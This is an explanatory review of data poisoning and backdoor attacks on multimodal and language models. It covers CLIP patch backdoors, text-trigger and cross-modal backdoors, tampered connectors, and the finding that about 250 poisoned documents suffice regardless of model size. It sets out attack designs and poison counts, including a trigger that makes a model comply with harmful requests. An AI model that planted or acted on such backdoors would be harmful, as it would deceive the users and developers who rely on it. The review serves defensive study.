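# Data poisoning of multimodal models and its spread from one modality to another

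## What is data poisoning, and what is special about models trained on images and text?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. It is an old worry in machine learning, and it is pressing for models that work with images and text together because developers train them on millions or billions of captioned pictures copied from the web. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as images, text or audio, and a multimodal model handles several of them.

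Suppose an attacker pastes the same small checkerboard patch onto a few hundred ordinary photographs of kitchens, dogs and streets, then posts them online with captions about basketball. A developer scrapes them along with three million normal pairs of pictures and captions, and trains a model on the whole set. The model classifies normal pictures as well as it would have without the poisoned ones, but it tends to label any picture with the patch "basketball". Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested this kind of attack on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions. When they put 300 poisoned pairs into a dataset of 3 million, the attack worked about half the time, and accuracy on ordinary images did not drop by a statistically significant amount.

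### The basic terms

The patch attack creates a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger here is a patch, but it can also be a phrase or a concept. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, traces backdoor attacks to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers that put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. It dates the first known poisoning attack of any kind to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms.

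In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one input, such as a photograph, and makes the model misread it. This needs no trigger, so the attacker has less to do later than someone who has planted a backdoor, who must still get the trigger into an input once the model is in use. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the test data.

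Nearly every experiment reports two numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, so 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million is a rate of 0.01%. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Targeted poisoning aims at a single input, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and measured the share that gave the target image the attacker's label. That share was 40% with three poisoned pairs in 3 million.

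A high success rate means little by itself, because a model that answered "basketball" to every input would score 100%. Researchers therefore also measure performance on clean inputs, and the more careful ones count how often the attacker's output appears without the trigger.

### Attacks that leave the training data alone

Multimodal models can fail in ways that look like poisoning without having been poisoned. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an unpoisoned model gets it wrong. Prompt injection exploits the way applications mix untrusted content with trusted instructions. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes how attackers hide a command in an image or a sound clip so that the model follows it as though the user had typed it.

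Poisoning puts a fault into the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), whereas an adversarial example or an injected prompt does its damage through the input and leaves the weights as the developer made them. Jain and colleagues stress that a fault in the weights can stay inactive during evaluation and then reach every downstream user of the model. Cleaning a dataset therefore doesn't protect a clean model from a doctored image, and inspecting a model before release may well miss a backdoor if nobody thinks to try its trigger.

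The literature does not always separate these terms so clearly. *Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026), a review that has not been peer reviewed, includes "test-time backdoor attacks" in which the attacker perturbs images without changing the training data. By the definitions above, these are adversarial inputs. A reader who takes them for backdoors could wrongly conclude that filtering the training data failed to stop them, when there was no poisoned data to remove.

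### Three kinds of model and what they learn from

A contrastive model such as CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a position in a space. Training moves the vectors of matching pictures and captions closer together and pushes mismatched ones apart. This creates a shared embedding space, where a picture and a sentence can be compared directly. To classify a photograph, a user writes one caption per candidate label ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog") and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the photograph's. After training, many developers keep only the image encoder and use it as the front end of another system.

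Contrastive models learn from image-caption pairs during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model picks up general patterns from a large amount of data. Conceptual Captions, the dataset used in the patch experiment, has about 3 million pairs, and LAION-5B, a web collection, has 5.85 billion.

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It has an encoder, a language model, and a connector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The language model then processes the image as a series of extra words alongside the user's question. In LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, the encoder comes from CLIP and the language model is Vicuna. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5's connector has about 21 million parameters,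 well under 1% of the size of the language model.

Assembling such a model takes relatively little data. LLaVA-1.5 used about 0.6 million examples for pretraining, mostly to train the connector, and about 0.7 million for instruction tuning. Its encoder and language model had already been trained on far larger datasets. Instruction tuning is further training on examples that each contain an image, an instruction and a response, such as a street photograph, the question "What is the man holding?" and the answer "An umbrella". The smaller the dataset, the fewer examples an attacker needs to reach a given poisoning rate. One per cent of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data is about 7,000 examples, while one per cent of LAION-5B is over 58 million.

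Text-to-image generators do the reverse, taking a caption and producing a picture. Many of them are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise that has been added to training pictures step by step. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the caption. Text-to-image generators are also pretrained on captioned images, so a false caption teaches them to draw the wrong thing, much as it teaches a contrastive model to recognise the wrong thing. Instruction tuning in the sense above applies to vision-language models rather than image generators, because vision-language models answer in text.

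### Who controls the training

The patch experiment is a data-level attack, in which the attacker supplies some of the training examples and someone else chooses the model, trains it and decides how to use it. In a training-level attack, the attacker trains or alters a model or one of its components and then distributes it, for instance by uploading it to a public repository.

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that runs twelve backdoor attacks on two vision-language models, makes the distinction exact. Training a backdoored model means minimising a sum of two errors:

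$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\left[\mathcal{L}_c\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\left[\mathcal{L}_b\right]$$

The first term measures how far the model's answers on clean examples are from the right ones. The second measures how far its answers on poisoned examples are from what the attacker wants, and λ sets the weight of this second term. A data-level attacker can choose only the content of the poisoned examples, so both terms use the developer's ordinary loss and λ equals 1. A training-level attacker can also design the second loss, raise λ, or change which parts of the model learn. Training-level attackers usually poison data as well, which is one reason the two kinds of attack are easy to confuse in published work.

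Published success rates come from both settings, so comparing them directly doesn't show whose poisoned pairs are more effective. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 99.99% on contrastive models at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Carlini and Terzis reached 50% five years earlier, but at one-thirtieth of that poisoning rate. *BadCLIP++* also covers two attackers, one who only slips pairs into a dataset and one who runs the pretraining and releases the model. Its full method adds terms to the training objective that help the backdoor survive later fine-tuning, which only the second attacker can do.

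An attack's success rate depends heavily on the attacker's goal, even when the attacker's powers are held fixed. In *BackdoorVLM*, the same simple text trigger on LLaVA-1.5, at a poisoning rate of about 1%, succeeded 100% of the time when the gowas to produce a fixed refusal message and 73% of the time when the goal was to swap one concept for another.

*Meta-Research on Backdoors* reviewed 16 papers and found that 14 used custom datasets that did not overlap, and only a quarter justified their assumptions about what the attacker can do. The exact shares deserve little weight because the sample is small and the review is a preprint. The overall criticism still seems right, and *BackdoorVLM* makes it too, calling the threat models in earlier work "often incomparable".

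### What changes when the training data are images and text

To train an ordinary image classifier, someone gives every picture a label from a fixed list. An outsider may manage to submit odd pictures but usually cannot choose their labels. Vassilev and colleagues point out that poisoning is easy for an attacker who does control the labels, because the model will learn a wrong label from several mislabeled examples. Most research on targeted poisoning therefore studies the harder case, where the attacker cannot control the labels.

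Training on images and text makes poisoning easier because the attacker can again choose the label: the caption serves as the label, and whoever posts the image writes the caption. Captions also aren't limited to a fixed list of classes, so the attacker can target anything a sentence can describe. But the attacker has less control over a contrastive model than over a classifier. A classifier has to connect the image with its given label, whereas a contrastive model can accommodate a false pair by moving the image's vector, the caption's vector, or both. Carlini and Terzis say this makes contrastive models harder to poison than classifiers, since the attacker can only try to influence where the image's vector ends up and hope that a wrong classification follows.

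Nobody checks the pairs by hand, and at this scale it is hard to see how anyone could. One person spending one second on each pair in LAION-5B would need about 185 years. Developers clean the data automatically, for example by removing duplicate images, but they designed this cleaning for accidental problems, and an attacker who knows about it can work around it. Developers still have good reasons to use such data. Labelling ImageNet, the standard hand-labelled collection of 1.4 million images, cost an estimated several million dollars, and models trained on noisy web data have performed better on unfamiliar test images than models trained on ImageNet alone. Training only on reviewed data is sound security advice, but developers who followed it would give up much of what made these models work.

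The other peculiarity of multimodal models is that developers often assemble them from parts that other people trained. A team using PandaGPT, a system that accepts several modalities, downloads the encoder and the language model from their official sources and the connector as a separate file. Wang and colleagues argue that the connector is an attractive target for tampering because it is small, takes little compute to train, and carries everything the encoder passes to the language model. A compromised copy of a popular encoder could also end up in many different products.

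### How poison may cross from one modality to another

Poison placed in one modality can affect another through a joint training loss. Contrastive training compares images with captions using a single loss and updates both encoders to reduce it. A poisoned pair can therefore change how the model classifies images even if only the caption is false. Carlini and Terzis focused on the image encoder but confirmed that an attacker can also target the text encoder.

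An attack can also enter through a reused encoder. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes BadVision, a training-level attack that alters a vision encoder so that any image carrying the trigger produces nearly the same vectors as the attacker's target image. A language model connected to that encoder will describe the target image even though it is unaltered and working properly, because the vectors it receives are wrong.

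If a backdoor responds to a region of the shared embedding space, an input from any modality that lands in that region might trigger it. Inputs from other modalities do not land there without being altered, partly because of the modality gap, the distance that remains between the vectors of different modalities after training has aligned them. Wang and colleagues poisoned a connector using data from one modality, then altered inputs from other modalities until their vectors reached the poisoned region and triggered the planted response.

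In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) start with a vision-language model that has a backdoor triggered by a word, and search for small changes to an image that make its vectors resemble that word's vector. The altered image can activate the backdoor even though the user's question contains no trigger and nobody has tampered with the vision encoder. Both attacks combine poisoning with adversarial input. The attacker needs a model that already has a backdoor, and access to the weights of the relevant parts to compute the altered input, so neither experiment shows an ordinary photograph activating a text backdoor by accident.

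## How do a few hundred image-text pairs change a contrastive model?

A contrastive model learns from small batches of captioned pictures. Poisoned pairs go through the same loss calculation as clean ones, so the attack needs no flaw in the training code. The arithmetic of this training helps explain why a handful of poisoned pairs can be enough to change the model but often isn't.

### The loss and its gradient

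Suppose a batch contains $N$ pairs. The image encoder turns picture $i$ into a vector $u_i$, and the text encoder turns caption $k$ into a vector $v_k$, both scaled to length 1. Their dot product $u_i \cdot v_k$ is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each picture, the model converts these similarities into probabilities over all the captions in the batch:

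$$p_{ik} = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i \cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number, and the smaller it is, the more strongly the probabilities favour the closest caption. A mirror-image calculation runs from captions to pictures and gives $r_{ik}$, the probability that caption $k$ belongs to picture $i$ rather than to another picture in the batch. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, write CLIP's loss as the average of the two directions:

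$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log p_{ii} + \log r_{ii}\right)$$

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training takes small steps the opposite way. For the picture-to-caption half of the loss, *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) derives a gradient that separates the strength of the pull on a picture from its direction:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_{ii})}{\partial u_i} = -\frac{1-p_{ii}}{\tau}\left(v_i - \sum_{k\neq i}\frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ii}}\,v_k\right)$$

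The bracket contains the direction. A training step moves the picture towards its own caption and away from an average of the other captions, in which the captions closest to the picture count most. The caption-to-picture half adds a similar term, so the full gradient of the batch loss for one image vector is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial u_i} = -\frac{1}{2N\tau}\left[\left(v_i-\sum_{k}p_{ik}v_k\right)+\left(v_i-\sum_{k}r_{ik}v_k\right)\right]$$

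Because of the factor $1-p_{ii}$, a pair that the model has learned well, with $p_{ii}$ close to 1, has almost no effect on the training update. A poisoned pair, such as a photograph of a dog with a caption about basketball, starts with $p_{ii}$ close to 0, so it has nearly its full effect.

However, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman point out that clean pairs from the same category have similar gradients, which add up and move the model quickly, whereas a poisoned pair's gradient does not align with theirs. They found that poisoned images and captions approach each other more slowly than clean ones early in training, and that the attack works only if the model trains on the poisoned pairs repeatedly.

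### A poisoned pair in two dimensions

Two dimensions are enough to show the effect, though real embedding spaces have hundreds. In this example, the caption "a dog on a lawn" is at $(1, 0)$ and "a kid playing basketball" is at $(0, 1)$. A photograph of a dog is at $(0.96, 0.28)$, close to the dog caption. An attacker pairs this photograph with the basketball caption, and the training batch contains this pair and one clean pair with the dog caption.

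With $\tau = 0.5$, the photograph's probability of matching the basketball caption is 0.20, and the picture-to-caption loss is $-\log 0.20 \approx 1.59$. The gradient for the photograph is

$$-\frac{1-0.20}{0.5}\big((0,1)-(1,0)\big) \approx (1.59,\,-1.59)$$

so a step against it lowers the dog coordinate and raises the basketball one. The table follows the photograph through three steps of size 0.1, with both captions held still and the vector scaled back to length 1 each time.

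| Steps taken | Photograph's vector | Probability of the basketball caption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.20 |
| 1 | (0.88, 0.48) | 0.31 |
| 2 | (0.77, 0.64) | 0.44 |
| 3 | (0.66, 0.76) | 0.55 |

After the third step, the photograph is closer to the basketball caption than to the dog caption, even though its pixels haven't changed. A classifier that picks the nearest caption will therefore label it "basketball".

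In a real model, training changes the encoder's weights, which shifts the vectors of all pictures at once, not just one photograph's. Training on clean photographs of dogs also counteracts the poisoned pairs' effect on the weights. The attack therefore depends on the model's ability to memorise an exception. Carlini and Terzis expected this to work because models overfit their training data, and contrastive models show a larger gap between training and test performance than ordinary classifiers.

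### Moving the picture or moving the caption

The example kept the captions fixed, but training moves them too. If the photograph stays at $(0.96, 0.28)$ and the basketball caption moves to the same point, the loss on the poisoned pair drops from 1.59 to 0.65, nearly as low as the 0.60 it reached after the three steps above. The attacker gains very little from this, because a user who classifies the photograph won't compare it with that sentence about a kid playing basketball. They will use some other text, such as "a photo of a basketball", whose vector may not have moved at all.

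The loss does not favour moving the photograph's vector over moving the caption's, so Carlini and Terzis propose pairing the same photograph with many different captions about the false label. Changing the vector of that one photograph is then simpler than changing the vector of every caption.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose $m$ captions sit together at distance $d$ from the photograph, and measure the cost of closing the gap by the sum of the squared distances that the vectors travel. If the photograph covers a distance $a$ and each caption covers the rest, the cost is

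$$a^2 + m(d-a)^2$$

which is smallest at $a = \frac{m}{m+1}d$. With one caption, the photograph and the caption meet halfway. With three captions the photograph covers 75% of the distance, and with 35 it covers 97%. Gradient descent should give roughly the same split, because the photograph gets a pull from every poisoned pair and each caption gets a pull from only one. Clean data also help the attacker here. Genuine basketball photographs hold captions about basketball in place, so moving those captions would raise the loss on clean pairs.

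Carlini and Terzis argue for varied captions but did not test them against a single repeated one. The closest thing to a test is in *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which used machine-generated false captions to try to redirect 24 photographs, with 35 captions for each. Captions from a standard text generator, which tends to repeat itself, redirected 18 of the photographs. Filtering out near-duplicate captions raised this to 22, and a generator designed for variety brought it to 23. The results fit the argument, but the difference is only five photographs, and changing the generator may have changed the quality of the captions as well as their variety.

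### The founding experiments

Carlini and Terzis were the first to study poisoning in multimodal contrastive models. They trained CLIP from scratch on the 3 million image-text pairs of Conceptual Captions, with a ResNet-50 (a standard, fairly small image network) as the image encoder and a Transformer as the text encoder. They trained for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 1,024. For targeted poisoning, they picked a random photograph from the dataset's validation set, which the model does not train on, and a random false label from the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

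The 40% success rate with three poisoned pairs is high for so little exposure. Over 30 epochs, those pairs appear 90 times in total, among 90 million presentations of clean ones, and a random guess would hit the chosen label one time in a thousand. The backdoor needed 300 poisoned pairs to reach 50%. Both figures are for zero-shot use, where the model classifies pictures by comparing them with captions, without further training. Both are also rough, because with 32 models per test, chance alone could shift a rate near 50% by about 17 percentage points either way.

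It makes sense that the backdoor takes about a hundred times more pairs, because targeted poisoning only requires the model to memorise one picture. The backdoor has to work on pictures the model has never seen, so each poisoned pair uses a different photograph, and the patch is the only thing the photographs reliably share. In the poisoned model, Carlini and Terzis found that the vectors for two unrelated photographs typically had a similarity of about 0.1, which rose to 0.78 when both photographs had the patch.

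Measuring backdoor success with 32 models at each of three poisoning rates took nearly 10,000 GPU-hours. (The text gives the lowest rate as 0.0005%, but the plotted results start at 150 pairs, which is 0.005%, so the text seems to have an extra zero.) More detailed tests used a measure that needs less compute, with eight models trained per setting. This measure, the backdoor z-score, is the average similarity between patched pictures minus the average similarity between ordinary ones, divided by the spread of the ordinary similarities. The paper's formula divides by the variance, though the paper describes the result as a number of standard deviations.

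The standard patch was 16 by 16 pixels on a 224 by 224 picture, about half a per cent of its area. With 75 poisoned pairs, a 2 by 2 patch had no effect but a 4 by 4 patch did. The effect grew with patch size up to 16 by 16, then levelled off, and may have declined at 32 by 32. An effective patch can therefore be small enough to escape notice in a photograph. Later attacks such as BadCLIP optimise the pattern instead of using a plain checkerboard.

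The effect of patch placement depended on the number of poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs, always putting the patch in the top left corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while placing it at random gave almost zero. Above roughly 300 pairs, the order reversed. Adding more corner patches helped only slightly, while random placement became far more effective and made the backdoor work wherever the patch appeared in a test picture. Carlini and Terzis had expected random placement to be worse throughout. I think a fixed position is easier to learn from few examples, while varied positions force the encoder to learn the patch itself, but nobody tested that explanation.

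The z-score measures whether patched pictures have similar vectors, but not whether those vectors are near the attacker's label. Carlini and Terzis defend it by showing that the more similar two pictures' vectors are, the more likely the pictures are to share a label. The z-score is good evidence that the patch changes the encoder, but weaker evidence of what a finished system would output.

A developer who keeps only CLIP's image encoder can pass labelled pictures through it and train a linear classifier, which scores each label by a weighted sum of the numbers in the encoder's output vector. Carlini and Terzis trained such classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Targeted poisoning fooled the linear classifier in exactly the cases where it fooled zero-shot classification. With the backdoor, zero-shot classification could fail while the linear classifier still worked.

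They did not explain this, and the modality gap does not seem to be the reason. Poisoning pulls patched pictures towards basketball captions, whose vectors may lie some way from those of real basketball pictures, but that should make targeted poisoning fail on linear classifiers too, and it doesn't. Perhaps the vector of a patched dog picture keeps enough information about the dog for a classifier trained on labelled pictures to recognise it, whereas the vector of a single memorised photograph can move all the way to its target. Whatever the cause, the 50% figure does not apply to every system that uses a poisoned encoder.

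Carlini and Terzis also compare their poisoning rates with those of earlier attacks on ordinary classifiers, which needed to poison about 1% of the training data on average. Their rates are lower partly because their attacker has more freedom. The earlier attacks used clean-label poison, in which the picture and its label appear to match to a human viewer, while their attacker can use obvious mismatches, such as a dog captioned as a basketball game.

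### Poison on the text side

These experiments targeted the image encoder. Text matters just as much in an image search engine, where the user types a query and the system returns the pictures with the closest vectors. Yang, He and colleagues attacked this kind of search in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2023). They started from OpenAI's pretrained CLIP and added poison only while fine-tuning it for 10 epochs on much smaller collections of captioned photographs.

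The main attack paired captions about sheep with photographs of aeroplanes, so that new queries about sheep would return aeroplane pictures the model had never seen. The trigger is the whole concept of sheep rather than a fixed word, so "two lambs graze on grass" should work as well as "a white sheep". This makes the attack closer to a backdoor than to targeted poisoning. With 125 poisoned pairs, 0.08% of the data, an aeroplane appeared in the top ten results for 94% of sheep queries, compared with 20% of randomly chosen queries.

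A similar attack on the larger COCO dataset, with 1,420 poisoned pairs, put a dog in the top ten results for 52% of queries about boats, but almost never in first place. When Yang and colleagues tried every combination of 20 classes, "person" was the hardest target, apparently because many photographs labelled as chairs or television screens also had people in them, and the model kept learning what people look like from the correct captions of those photographs.

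To find out which encoder the poisoning worked through, they froze one encoder at a time so that fine-tuning could not change it. The table gives averages over five runs of the sheep attack. The best rank is the position of the highest-placed aeroplane, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Encoders that could change | Aeroplane in first place | Aeroplane in top five | Average best rank |
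| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 20.8% | 86.1% | 2.4 |
| Image only | 13.0% | 83.4% | 2.8 |
| Text only | 25.1% | 75.4% | 3.8 |
| Neither | 0% | 0.3% | 83.6 |

Changing either encoder alone can produce most of the attack's effect, so protecting only one would not protect the search engine. This also supports the point that a poisoned pair can lower the loss in two ways. Changing only the text encoder made an aeroplane the top result more often, while changing only the image encoder did more to lift aeroplanes into the top five.

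Yang and colleagues give conflicting results on whether poisoning changes the image encoder or the text encoder more. They compared the vectors from poisoned and clean models, and report in their main text that image vectors moved further. They found the same in a check with one caption per picture (0.047 for images, 0.044 for text). But when they repeated the original comparison five times, text vectors moved further (0.103, against 0.094 for images), a difference they reported as statistically significant. Because the gaps are small and in opposite directions, the experiment does not show which modality is more vulnerable.

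### Better captions and text triggers

Yao and colleagues moved text poisoning from fine-tuning to pretraining. They trained CLIP from scratch, again with a ResNet-50, on 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions and separately on 1 million from YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from the web. They reasoned that ordinary captions make imperfect poison because they include unrelated details. In "people watch the zebras from the deck of the tent", for example, the people and the tent pull the vector away from the idea of a zebra. Their attack, ToxicTextCLIP, favours captions whose background suits the false label, such as grassland for zebras, and generates more like them. It uses a separate public copy of CLIP to evaluate the captions, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's model.

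On Conceptual Captions, the method redirected 23 of the 24 photographs, compared with 15 for the caption-swapping method of Yang and colleagues. On YFCC, the counts were 22 and 16. Yao and colleagues call this text poisoning, but their method pairs unaltered photographs with false captions, as the founding experiments did, and improves only the captions.

Their backdoors depart further from the earlier work because the trigger is in the text. They added either a rare nonsense word or a polite request for high-quality results to captions and paired these with pictures of boats. The aim was for a model trained on these pairs to return boats when the trigger was added to an unrelated query. On Conceptual Captions, a boat came first for 92.7% of queries with the word and 98.7% with the request, compared with 0.4% in a clean model. Even the cruder method of attaching the same triggers to randomly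 chosen captions gave 72.1% and 64.4%.

On YFCC the rates fell to 70.6% and 79.1%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to noisier data, but the model was also weak, with a clean accuracy of 11.0%. Targeted poisoning lowered that to 9.0%, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the model kept its clean performance. On Conceptual Captions, clean accuracy fell less, from 33.4% to 32.2%.

They also tried the backdoored text encoder in CLIPDraw, a program that uses CLIP to draw pictures that match a text. Given a prompt for a cat with the trigger sentence attached, it produced an image that scored as a boat with near certainty. They report only one prompt, so the result shows that a text backdoor can affect an image generator but not how often it does.

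### Combining poison in both modalities

Yao and colleagues ran two tests that combined their poisoned captions with image-based attacks. In one, adding the captions raised the success rate of MetaPoison, which subtly alters training images, from 27.5% to 35.2%. In the other, adding them to Carlini and Terzis's patch backdoor raised the share of first-place hits from 79.3% to 85.7%.

They describe this as a synergy between modalities, but the evidence for that is thin. Neither test includes the poisoned captions alone. In the main experiment, those captions alone succeeded 95.8% of the time, far above the 35.2% for the combination, although the two set-ups may not be comparable. A patch backdoor already needs captions about the false label, so the second test may only show that better captions make a better backdoor.

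Yao and colleagues left two other combinations untested. They set aside poisoned images with a text trigger because no suitable image-side method existed, and they dismissed a trigger split between image and text as conspicuous and impractical. An attacker might disagree, since a backdoor that needs both parts is less likely to be activated by accident during testing.

### The missing experiments at scale

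None of these experiments poisoned a pretraining run as large as the original CLIP's, let alone a current commercial model's. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs, and Google trained the similar ALIGN on about a billion. Yao and colleagues used 1 million pairs per model. Carlini and Terzis mostly used 3 million, with some targeted tests on 15 million, and the only other model sizes they tried were smaller. Yang and colleagues attacked a CLIP model pretrained on 400 million pairs, but they added the poison afterwards, in a small fine-tuning set where 125 pairs made up a much larger share of the data than they would have in pretraining.

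Compute is an obvious reason. Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU-hours to train one small model on 3 million pairs. At that rate, training one model on 400 million pairs would take around 13,000 GPU-hours, and training 32 such models would take more than 400,000. Larger encoders would need even more.

The experiments also put every poisoned pair into the final training set, whereas a real attacker can't be sure that a scraper will collect a page or that a filter will keep it. Yao and colleagues tested only English captions and warn that results may differ in specialised fields such as medical or satellite imagery.

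The gap in scale makes it difficult to say how many poisoned pairs an attack on a large model would need. A backdoor that requires poisoning 0.01% of the data would take 40,000 pairs in CLIP's original dataset. If success depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share of the data, a few hundred might still be enough.

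## How many poisoned examples are needed, and does more clean data dilute them?

An attack's success might depend on the poisoning rate, meaning the share of training examples that are poisoned, or on the absolute number of poisoned examples. If the rate matters, doubling the clean data would force the attacker to double the poison, and the largest datasets would be the safest. If the absolute number matters, a few hundred poisoned pairs would be as dangerous among 400 million clean ones as among 3 million.

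Adding clean data could plausibly dilute the poisoned examples or have little effect on them. Training on clean pairs between poisoned ones moves the model's weights back towards normal behaviour, and more clean pairs move them further. But ordinary photographs don't contain the attacker's patch, so training on them does little to weaken the association the model has learned with it.

To test whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or their rate in the dataset, researchers can hold the number fixed and add clean data, which should weaken the attack only if the rate matters. They can also hold the rate fixed and enlarge the dataset, which should strengthen the attack only if the number matters. A more common experiment, poisoning more of a fixed-size dataset, can't settle the question because it raises both the number and the rate.

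### Scaling tests on contrastive models

Carlini and Terzis held the number of poisoned pairs fixed and varied the training set from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about as strong at 3 million as at 50,000, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it stayed strong up to 1 million and weakened at 2 million and 3 million. They measured strength by the backdoor z-score, not by how often the model gave the attacker's label.

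The results suggest that once a dataset contains enough poisoned pairs, adding clean data does not weaken the attack. They are also evidence against a simple proportional relationship between the poisoning rate and the attack's success, since a 60-fold drop in the rate made almost no difference.

However, the results could also mean that a backdoor weakens once the poisoning rate falls below a threshold. The 75-pair backdoor was still strong at 0.0075% (75 in 1 million) but had weakened at 0.00375% (75 in 2 million). 300 poisoned pairs would reach those rates only in datasets of 4 million and 8 million pairs. The test stopped at 3 million, so the 300-pair backdoor was never tested at the rate where the 75-pair one had weakened.

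Their targeted poisoning results don't show whether the number of poisoned pairs or their proportion matters either. Three poisoned pairs in 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 in 15 million, the same proportion, succeeded 20% of the time. If only the proportion mattered, the success rates should match, and if only the number mattered, 15 pairs should do at least as well as three. The drop may be due to the 15 million pairs coming from a different collection, YFCC. It may also be due to chance, because a 20-point gap is only borderline significant with 32 models per figure.

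Yao and colleagues kept the poisoning rate of their captions fixed while varying the size of the training set. Success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples, then levelled off. They take this as evidence that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. This is the closest thing to a direct test on image-text training, but a CLIP model trained on a small sample is also worse overall, so part of the rise may come from better general training.

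Their results also show that the kind of clean data matters. In 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, 75 poisoned pairs or fewer were enough for the sentence trigger to put a boat in the top five results for over 80% of queries. In 1 million pairs from YFCC, 250 were needed. The datasets were the same size, so neither hypothesis explains the difference, which Yao and colleagues again attribute to YFCC's noisier data.

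Model size had a clearer effect. In Carlini and Terzis's tests, the backdoor never worked in a model with 1 million parameters. At 5 million parameters, results varied widely, with a z-score of 5.4 in one run and 0.3 in another. At 30 million, every run scored between 5.1 and 5.9. Developers usually enlarge the model and the dataset together, so a larger model's greater capacity to learn exceptions might offset some of the dilution from clean data. Carlini and Terzis did not test this combination, since they changed only one at a time.

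### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, increased model size and the amount of clean training data together, using text-only language models. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common estimate of the best use of a fixed computing budget. The largest models therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

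The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and trained three models for each configuration, 72 in all. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable the output is, and counted a rise above 50 as noticeable damage. With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 20 times smaller.

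Since model size and data grew together, their effects could still have cancelled out. Souly and colleagues partly checked for this by training the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The attack worked about as well, but those amounts cover only a fourfold range.

They also resumed the training of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen so far. But when they put more poisoned examples in each training batch, the attack required more of them in total. They suspect that the backdoor requires a certain number of separate training steps that include poison. If so, scattering poisoned examples across a huge dataset weakens the attack less than the low poisoning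 rate suggests.

### Adding clean data during fine-tuning

The fine-tuning tests cover a wider range of clean data with the model held constant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than the rate. They fitted a formula to the results, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples:

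$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 for a 50% success rate, and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. If success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, the second figure would be 1,700. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit nearly as well, so this one summarizes their results but is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

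OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo showed a similar pattern. The switch to German succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The number needed is therefore roughly constant only when the training settings stay the same.

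The clean data, mostly harmless instructions unrelated to the backdoor, also limits what the Llama test can show. For every poisoned example, the researchers added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so the number of refusals grew in proportion to the number of poisoned examples. The test shows that unrelated data dilutes the poison very little, but not whether a large surplus of refusals would have weakened the backdoor.

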